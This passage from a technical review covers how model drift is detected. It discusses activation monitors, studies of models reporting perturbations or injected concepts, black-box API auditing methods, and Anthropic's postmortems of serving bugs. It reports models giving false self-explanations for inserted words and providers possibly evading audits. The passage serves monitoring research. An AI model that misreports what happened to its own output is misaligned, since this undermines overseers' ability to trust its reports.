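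The differences in false alarms were larger. Among altered models that had lost less than 1% of accuracy, Raju's measure and CKA each raised an alarm in 7.3% of cases, and Procrustes in 44%. (A figure caption gives 6.5% for Raju's measure and 38.7% for Procrustes.) But many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays about the same, so some alarms that Raju counts as false may have correctly detected behavioural drift.

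### Why activations can move without changing behaviour

Many shifts in activations do not change which token the model chooses, either because the top token leads the next by a wide margin or because later layers reduce the disturbance, as in the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found.

Nghiem and colleagues tested this with questions about extreme sports. They trained one copy of each model on dangerous answers and another on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama and Qwen, harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as dangerous training did. But the harmlessly trained models gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the dangerously trained ones, so distance alone would have been a poor guide. The monitor did better because it also used the pattern across the seven directions. It missed 6.2% of the dangerously trained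 copies and had a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

Behavioural tests sometimes fail to reveal a change in behaviour. In Kaplan's study, for example, reasoning masked drift that internal readings had picked up. But a small internal reading cannot rule out drift on borderline questions, where very little internal movement can flip a near tie between tokens.

### Asking a model which sentence was disturbed

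In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tested whether models can report noise in their own activations. They showed a model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one, and asked it which one. An April 2026 version covered four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and the current version covers eight with up to 36 billion.

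The researchers perturbed the attention and MLP outputs of every layer with either dropout, which sets each number to zero with probability $p$ and enlarges the rest to compensate, or Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When the perturbation was strong enough, all eight models chose the right sentence at least about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most reached 100%. Most models reached 90% even when the perturbed sentence was only three tokens long.

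A disturbance might make a model choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check this, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would answer only half of these questions correctly. All the models answered almost perfectly until the disturbance became very strong.

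Each model can therefore locate the disturbance over a range of disturbance strengths while still answering at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. The table gives five examples. The lower limit of each range is the last strength tested before the disturbance began to affect the model's choice.

| Model | Dropout rate | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06–0.46 | 0.003–0.010 |
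| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10–0.52 | 0.001–0.004 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.14–0.68 | 0.006–0.014 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18–0.54 | 0.10–0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36–0.86 | 0.14–0.27 |

The noise limits differ enormously between models, presumably because σ is an absolute amount and some models have much larger activations than others.

Fornasiere and colleagues also tested whether the models were just choosing the less probable sentence, and ruled this out for most of the models. The ability does not seem to come from training in conversation, because a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained only to predict text already performed above chance. Every later version exceeded 95%.

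Detecting drift in practice is harder because there may be no undisturbed sentence for comparison. When the researchers showed only one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it, no model answered "yes" for more than 12.6% of undisturbed sentences. At the strongest disturbances, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. Olmo-3.1-32B rarely answered "yes" at all.

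A false-alarm rate of 12.6% would be a serious problem if disturbances were rare. If only 10 of 1,000 sentences were disturbed, a model with that rate would raise about 125 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

The evidence that models can identify the type of disturbance is weaker. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as the disturbance grew stronger. In the April version, Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout". Between the weakest and strongest settings, its accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.2% on dropout cases and from 4.3% to 15.5% on noise cases. Its average across the two types rose from about 50% to 57%.

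With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B was less one-sided and chose "jitter" for up to 89.6% of the noise cases. No such pattern appeared with 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "rotation" and "permutation", so the meaning of the words seems to have mattered.

Labelled examples in the prompt helped. After nine pairs of examples, Qwen3-32B's average accuracy was just above 70%. With a single pair, it usually did better with correct labels than with swapped ones, by up to 21 points. Olmo-3.1-32B seemed to learn the wrong distinction, treating any strong disturbance as dropout. It scored up to 75% when the dropout was strong and the noise weak, but as low as 25% when the dropout was weak and the noise strong.

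None of these tests very closely reproduces the effect of permanently altering a model. The researchers disturbed only one sentence of the prompt, whereas a permanent change such as quantisation affects every token. They list quantisation as a question for future work.

### Injected concepts and the dispute over introspection

Dropout and noise don't represent anything, but other researchers have injected vectors that represent concepts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey took the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words.

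Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Random vectors, which are more like ordinary damage, had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

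Lindsey also tested whether a model could recognise words it had not generated. When Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated prompt, the model later described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model described the word as intentional. This suggests that the model's later answer depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

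Critics disagree about what such reports show. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), written before Lindsey's experiments, proposes a fairly undemanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. In the paper's first example, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. That report does not meet the definition, because Gemini could not have read the poem aloud. The second example does, because Gemini correctly judged from the style of its own replies that its temperature setting was low.

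But any reader could make the same judgement from the same replies. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter definition, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. This standard is also sensible for drift detection, because there is no need to ask the model if an outsider can learn as much from the text.

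Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen reported up to 53.9% of the injections, depending on the layer, but named at most 13.9% of the concepts correctly. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and that correct names come mostly from the injected vector pushing the model towards related words.

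Even the reports of an injection depend heavily on the wording of the question. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to answer "yes" when asked about an injection into another model. At one of the better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real. But they have withdrawn their earlier claim that the models have direct access to their own states, because making the prompt longer removed much of the evidence for it.

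Smaller models may not really detect injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made small open models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this bias fully explained their apparent detections. But a yes-bias cannot explain every result. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and never reported an injection when there was none. It named the concept in only 3.3% of trials.

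Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also object that the model's state in Lindsey's experiment is unusual only when someone has injected a vector, so a model that could detect any unusual state would do equally well. They therefore added trials that used the prompt, rather than an injected vector, to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even though the instructions explained the difference.

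*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an unusual internal state can itself be a form of introspection. The disagreement is partly about how to define introspection, but the experiment matters for drift detection under either definition, because if an odd prompt and a damaged model produce the same report, the report cannot establish damage.

### Words swapped in a model's output

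In all of these experiments, the researchers asked the model about a disturbance. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models would mention one without being asked. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" in their output with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and each model continued from the altered text. The software directly changed only the text, not the weights or activations, so this is not an internal perturbation. It does show how little a model may say about a disturbance that clearly affects it.

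Cetoli measured surprisal, the negative log probability of a token, over the eight tokens after each replacement. In all 19 models, average surprisal was higher than in an unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. The increase does not require self-monitoring, because text is usually harder to predict after a word that makes no sense.

Three of the 19 tested language models classified the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 1% to 46% remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted, and no model exceeded 1.3%. Replies that explained the odd word usually attributed it to a typing error, a joke or the user. After the software inserted "Rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B's reply included an apology and the claim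 that it had meant to write "That's all!"

The design made accurate reports difficult. If a model tried to write that "the" had been replaced, the software replaced that "the" too. One model wrote, "Lantern is replaced with lantern." The near absence of reports is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but the false explanations are still a reason not to rely on a model's own account.

Someone monitoring these models would have learned more from their token probabilities than from their comments, because the models whose probabilities changed most did not comment most often. Surprisal rose most in gpt-oss-20B, by 0.54 nats, but only 13% of its replies contained a remark about an odd word. In Qwen2.5-14B, surprisal rose by 0.18 nats, and 46% of replies contained one.

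## Monitoring served models from outside

People who reach a model only through an API have to judge from its replies to their prompts whether the provider still serves the same model, because they cannot inspect its activations or weights. They compare the replies with ones they saved earlier or, if the weights are public, with those from a copy they run themselves. Some APIs also return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach did so, counting each pairing of a model and a provider as one endpoint.

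### ChatGPT in 2023

In mid-2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions openly, so the study measured the effects of known updates rather than searching for hidden ones.

The most striking result came from asking GPT-4 whether a number is prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to the first version of the paper, as quoted by Futurism. But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a blog post from AI as Normal Technology, reported a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. A model that switches from always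 guessing "yes" to always guessing "no" will fail a test made only of primes, even though its ability has not changed.

In a revised version of the paper, half of the 1,000 test numbers were composite, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1%, about what guessing would give. The March figure seems to conflict with the blog post's conclusion that all the versions were equally bad at the task, but the choice of composite numbers may explain the difference. The blog post's test excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised paper's composites were a random sample from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. In the paper's examples, the March version correctly ruled out such numbers.

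The average reply also shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Asking for reasoning had raised the March version's accuracy by 24 points, but it made almost no difference to the June version's.

The coding test raised a similar problem. It gave GPT-4 a set of 50 easy programming problems, and software ran the replies as written. The share that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, which made the replies invalid as programs. AI as Normal Technology objected that the study had counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure. When the researchers removed the extra text for the revised paper, the June version passed on 70% of the problems and the March version still on 52%, so the code itself had improved.

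The blog post distinguishes a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which providers often adjust by fine-tuning. It finds no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but acknowledges that this is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working or to developers whose programs require bare code.

Other results in the paper are less open to this objection. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. In an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice as a null test. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of the answers and the two June runs on 7.0%, so randomness explains only part of the change.

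### Comparing samples of text

Someone who only wants to know whether a model has changed does not need to grade its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples, one from the reference and one from the API. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a function $k$ that scores how similar two replies are:

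$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two replies from the reference to the same prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the API. The function $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but a reference reply and an API reply match at only 9. Before any rescaling, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the API served the reference model, replies from the two sources would also match at 12 positions on average, and the MMD would be zero apart from chance. The test checks whether the measured value is larger than chance would produce, for instance by shuffling the replies between the two groups.

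Partial matches provide some information about every pair of replies. Counting only identical replies would be simpler and, with unlimited data, would detect any difference, but a few hundred replies of 50 tokens each may include no identical pairs.

To test the method, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of ten replies per passage. The altered copies were either quantised or watermarked. Watermarking slightly biases a model's choice of words so that software can later recognise the text. With false alarms limited to 5%, the test's median power, the share of trials in which it detected a real change, was 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing a 16-bit copy from the 32-bit original.

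The test also detected fine-tuning on programming data more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the prompts were unrelated to programming. An observer therefore does not need to guess which topic a change affects. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to a model's choice of tools instead of its text.

In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models, for less than $1 per endpoint. The outputs of eleven differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than the outputs of a different language model would have. The test could not show whether the cause was quantisation, a software error or something else.

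Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, were concerned that a dishonest provider might recognise repeated test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Their method therefore sends each prompt to the API only once and uses ordinary user questions. It works as follows:

1. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one reply from the API and 100 from a trusted local copy of the model.
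2. The local copy scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are. If the three tokens of a reply were the copy's first, first and fourth choices, the score is the average of log 1, log 1 and log 4, or 0.46.
3. The auditor finds the API reply's position among the local ones. If it scores higher than 62 of the 100, its position is 0.62. Software breaks ties at random.
4. If the two models are the same, the 100 positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A statistical test checks whether they are.

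If damage makes the served model choose less likely tokens, for example, too many positions will be close to 1.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends some share of its requests to a quantised copy of its model. Each score below is a test's power averaged over shares from 0% to 100%. A test that could not detect anything but used its full allowance of false alarms would score about 0.05.

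| Quantised copy | Rank-based test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was usually better at 4 bits, but it was useless for the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma and weak for the 8-bit Llama. Gao and colleagues had found their equality test effective against 8-bit copies. They used 250 replies of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1, while Zhu and colleagues allowed 100 replies of up to 30 tokens at temperature 0.5. The models differed too, so it is unclear how much of the gap more and longer replies would close. A user who runs the test with only 100 short replies and finds nothing has little reason to rule out 8-bit quantisation.

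On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both found clear differences in Llama at two providers. But the equality test also flagged Mistral at a third provider in every trial, while the rank-based test rarely did. The provider's software had dropped the space at the beginning of each reply. This version of the equality test compared replies character by character, so the missing space shifted everything after it by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the equality test flagged Mistral in only 21% of trials.

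The rank-based test needs a local copy of the model, so it cannot check one whose weights are secret. An equality test can use earlier replies from the same API as its reference, but it then detects only changes since those replies.

### Tracking log probabilities

A text reply shows which token the model selected but not how likely the alternatives were. Log probabilities contain this information, so a single token of output can reveal a shift that would take many text replies to detect. In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues propose logprob tracking, which sends the API the one-letter prompt "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (between 5 and 20, depending on the provider).

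The values vary slightly between requests even if nothing has changed, so the method compares averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\big|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the earlier and later samples, and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear in either sample. If three tokens shift by 0.03, 0.10 and 0.20, $S$ is 0.11. When a token is missing from a returned list, the software assigns it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

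A permutation test, like the one Rauba and colleagues use, then shuffles the responses between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples give an $S$ at least as large as the observed value.

The prompt "x" can reveal an unrelated change to a model because fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter nearly all of the model's weights, and so affect the probabilities after almost any prompt. In the experiments, the longest prompt, at about 33 tokens, was only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

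Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on TinyChange, their collection of fine-tuned, pruned and noisy copies of five models. They built it because earlier studies had tested detection methods on only a few arbitrary changes. TinyChange varies the strength of each type of change, mostly by factors of two. The standard deviation of the noise, for example, ranges from about 0.00003 to 1. Some copies were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

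The fine-tuning data was real conversations with GPT-4, which resemble what chat models already produce, so the changes should be hard to notice. The researchers mixed the test prompts with other simulated traffic to reproduce the variation of a busy server.

They compared logprob tracking with Gao and colleagues' equality test and with a small benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that the test statistic is larger when the original is compared with a changed copy than when it is compared with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

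| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Equality test | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the small benchmark overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy could be due to chance. Their costs differ by more than 2,000-fold. The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one response per prompt each hour. A full test compares ten responses per prompt from before a possible change with ten from after it, so at that rate an observer would need about ten hours to collect the later sample.

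The benchmark did well partly because the researchers averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question instead of comparing overall accuracy. This kept gains on some questions from cancelling losses on others.

Logprob tracking had a clearer advantage for small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning removed only about a thousandth of the weights. The small benchmark reached that AUC only when a sixteenth were removed, and the equality test only when half were. Logprob tracking also detected fine-tuning on a single conversation.

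All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, probably because it changes the weights so little. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. TinyChange contains no quantised copies, so these figures do not show how well logprob tracking would detect the 8-bit versions that Zhu and colleagues' test missed.

A one-token test can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as one that makes a model end its replies sooner. Providers can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

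### Border inputs

Most endpoints return no log probabilities, but an observer can get similar information from output tokens alone by choosing the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same authors, uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely next token.

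Suppose two tokens have equal logits, and a change to the model raises one of the logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and reliably detecting the difference would take hundreds of thousands of replies. At temperature 0.01, softmax first divides the logits by 0.01, so the difference between them becomes 1 and the probability rises to 73%. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough to detect the change. If one token's logit had been higher by 1 from the start, the model would have chosen that token almost every time at these low temperatures, both before and after the change.

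The paper makes this precise with a signal-to-noise ratio. Let $h$ be the direction in which the weights change, $J$ the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into changes in the logits, $p$ the token probabilities, and $T$ the temperature. Then

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\;h^{\top}J^{\top}\,\Sigma(p)\,J\,h, \qquad \Sigma(p)=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

The vector $Jh$ lists how fast each logit shifts, and the expression after $1/T^2$ is the variance of these rates, with each token weighted by its probability. If all the logits shift equally, the variance is zero, as it should be, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

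The ratio determines how many replies a test needs. For a small change of size $\varepsilon$ and a large number of replies $n$, the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the change with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \Phi\big(1.645-\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\;\text{SNR}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. Doubling the ratio therefore cuts the number of replies needed to a quarter.

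The main theorem shows that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token has the highest logit, so small changes become undetectable. If two or more tokens are exactly tied for the highest logit, the ratio grows without limit unless the change shifts all the tied logits equally, which almost no direction of change does.

The case of two tokens shows why. If the first has probability $p$, and the change shifts the difference between their logits at a rate of $d$, then

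$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

In a tie, $p(1-p)$ is always 1/4, so the ratio rises as $T$ falls. If one token leads, the other's probability shrinks exponentially as $T$ falls, which eventually outweighs the division by $T^2$. With $d=1$, the squared ratio is:

| Temperature | Exact tie | Lead of one logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |

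Exact ties should almost never occur if logits can take any value. In practice, computers round logits, and results also vary with the other traffic on the server, so when the top tokens are nearly tied, the API can return different ones across runs, even at temperature 0. This variation, a nuisance in most drift tests, helps an observer find sensitive prompts.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. This catches three quarters of prompts with an even split between two tokens. They then sampled each border input 50 times as a reference. Later checks sent five border inputs three times each and averaged the total variation between the reference and new answers. A single border input would be unreliable because an unchanged model with a 50:50 split gives the same answer all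 three times in a quarter of checks. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about 0.1%.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method performed close to logprob tracking, with an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. For fine-tuning on a single conversation, the AUC was 0.87. At a similar cost, the best text-only alternative, a version of the equality test at temperature 0, reached 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The $2.20 appears to pay for all 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking pays for one, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

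Of 131 commercial endpoints, 102 (78%) had at least one border input. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so its first token was not visible. Border inputs are also specific to a model. A border input for one endpoint was more likely than other prompts to be a border input for another provider's copy of the same model (odds ratio 2.4), but barely more likely to be one for a different model (1.07).

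After a real change, an observer may have to search for new border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same ordinary prompts for every model. Its system, Stability Monitor, needs 800 short requests per check. In controlled tests, it detected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

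### Changes on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025, sending each one a request every hour. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable.

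No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Because the threshold was strict, ordinary noise is unlikely to explain most of the alarms, but the study probably missed smaller changes. The 19 OpenAI endpoints raised no alarm, but proving that they stayed the same would require an equivalence test with a tolerance set in advance.

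In the later study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days using border inputs. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. In one case, the provider Together AI publicly announced that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with about twice as many weights. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had recently replaced that model with a newer version, and the researchers suggest, without direct evidence, that the other two providers may have done the same. The remaining five changes are unexplained.

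In December 2025, Stability Monitor detected a change in a model served by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Leshin and colleagues also found large differences between providers of a single model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, the service run by the model's maker, Moonshot, showed no changes, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's service raised an alarm. Such frequent alarms may reflect differences among the provider's machines more than a series of updates.

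An alarm from any of these methods means that the output distribution has changed, but does not identify the cause. A replaced model, lower numerical precision, a new system prompt or a new GPU can each trigger an alarm, and only some of these are internal perturbations.

An alarm does not show that a change is harmful either. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the names of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. The formatting GPT-4 added in June 2023 would also have raised an alarm, but the alarm could not have shown that the code had improved or that programs expecting bare code would fail. The researchers suggest using logprob tracking as an inexpensive first check that prompts a closer investigation. A user could then rerun saved tasks from their own work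 and examine the answers that changed.

Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch with so few samples. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving systems affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak. A check with 15 requests would have included only two or three affected ones on average, and their first token might still have been normal.

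## Faults in real hardware and serving software

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that answers had got worse. At first the complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three bugs that overlapped in time, all in the systems that serve the models.

### Three bugs at once

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had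 at least one misrouted message.

The second bug began on 25 August with a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug, which arose from a mismatch in number formats, could remove the most probable token from the list of candidates. Claude computed its token probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU natively uses FP32, a 32-bit format. To save time, the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to FP32 and left others in BF16.

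As a simplified example, suppose the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4001. The first token leads in FP32, but both numbers round to 0.4004 in BF16, so they tie and an operation that uses BF16 may pick the second token. When two steps of the sampling code ranked the top tokens differently for this reason, the most probable token was sometimes dropped.

Engineers had noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch itself and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a fast routine that finds the most probable tokens without sorting them exactly. The routine was supposed to make mistakes only about unlikely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong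 results.

A wide margin does not protect against this kind of fault, because the fault acts after the model has computed its probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal's hypothetical customer-service agent looks up the order 64% of the time. If the fault removed that option, the agent would never look up the order and would escalate the case 56% of the time, though each reply would still read well.

The bug was also hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it for Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it for Opus 3 because of user reports, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

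### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. None of these caught the bugs. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray token appears halfway through a solution but the model still reaches the right answer, the solution counts as a success on a benchmark that scores only the final answer. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules, which limit when engineers can read conversations, slowed the search for examples.

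The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved some operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also decided to run evaluations continuously on the production systems, which matters most for the routing bug because testing a correctly configured server cannot reveal that users' requests are going elsewhere.

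### Similar complaints about an unchanged model

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again reported worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes, and this time none was in the model or the arithmetic.

| Cause | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Answers seemed less intelligent |
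| A caching bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| A system prompt that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. The usual tests missed them again. Weeks of testing found no problem with the new system prompt. A 3% drop appeared only in one of a broader set of evaluations, run with the prompt's lines removed one at a time. Two unrelated internal experiments made the caching bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), a programmer, estimated in a blog post of the same name about the findings that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

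According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Her data showed a real change in behaviour, but not its source. Someone comparing text samples from Anthropic's API would have found no difference, because the API itself had not changed.

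Investigators do not always find a clear cause. In October 2025, OpenAI's team for Codex, a rival programming tool, investigated similar complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found a mixture of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour rather than a single large problem.

### Silent data corruption

Hardware can also produce wrong results when the software is correct. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without signalling an error. The cause may be a manufacturing defect, wear or, more rarely, radiation. Most servers protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which use extra bits to detect and repair most single-bit errors, but these codes do not check whether a processor has added or multiplied correctly.

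Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traces missing database rows to a faulty processor and reports that such cases can take months to resolve. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) report finding a few "mercurial" processor cores per several thousand machines at Google.

Testing every machine once is not enough. Meta (2022) compared two ways of testing its fleet. One method took about six months to find a set of faults. The other, which tests machines in production, found 70% of them within 15 days but missed the rest. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, and notes that a device may begin to fail only after months of use.

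### Training on faulty machines

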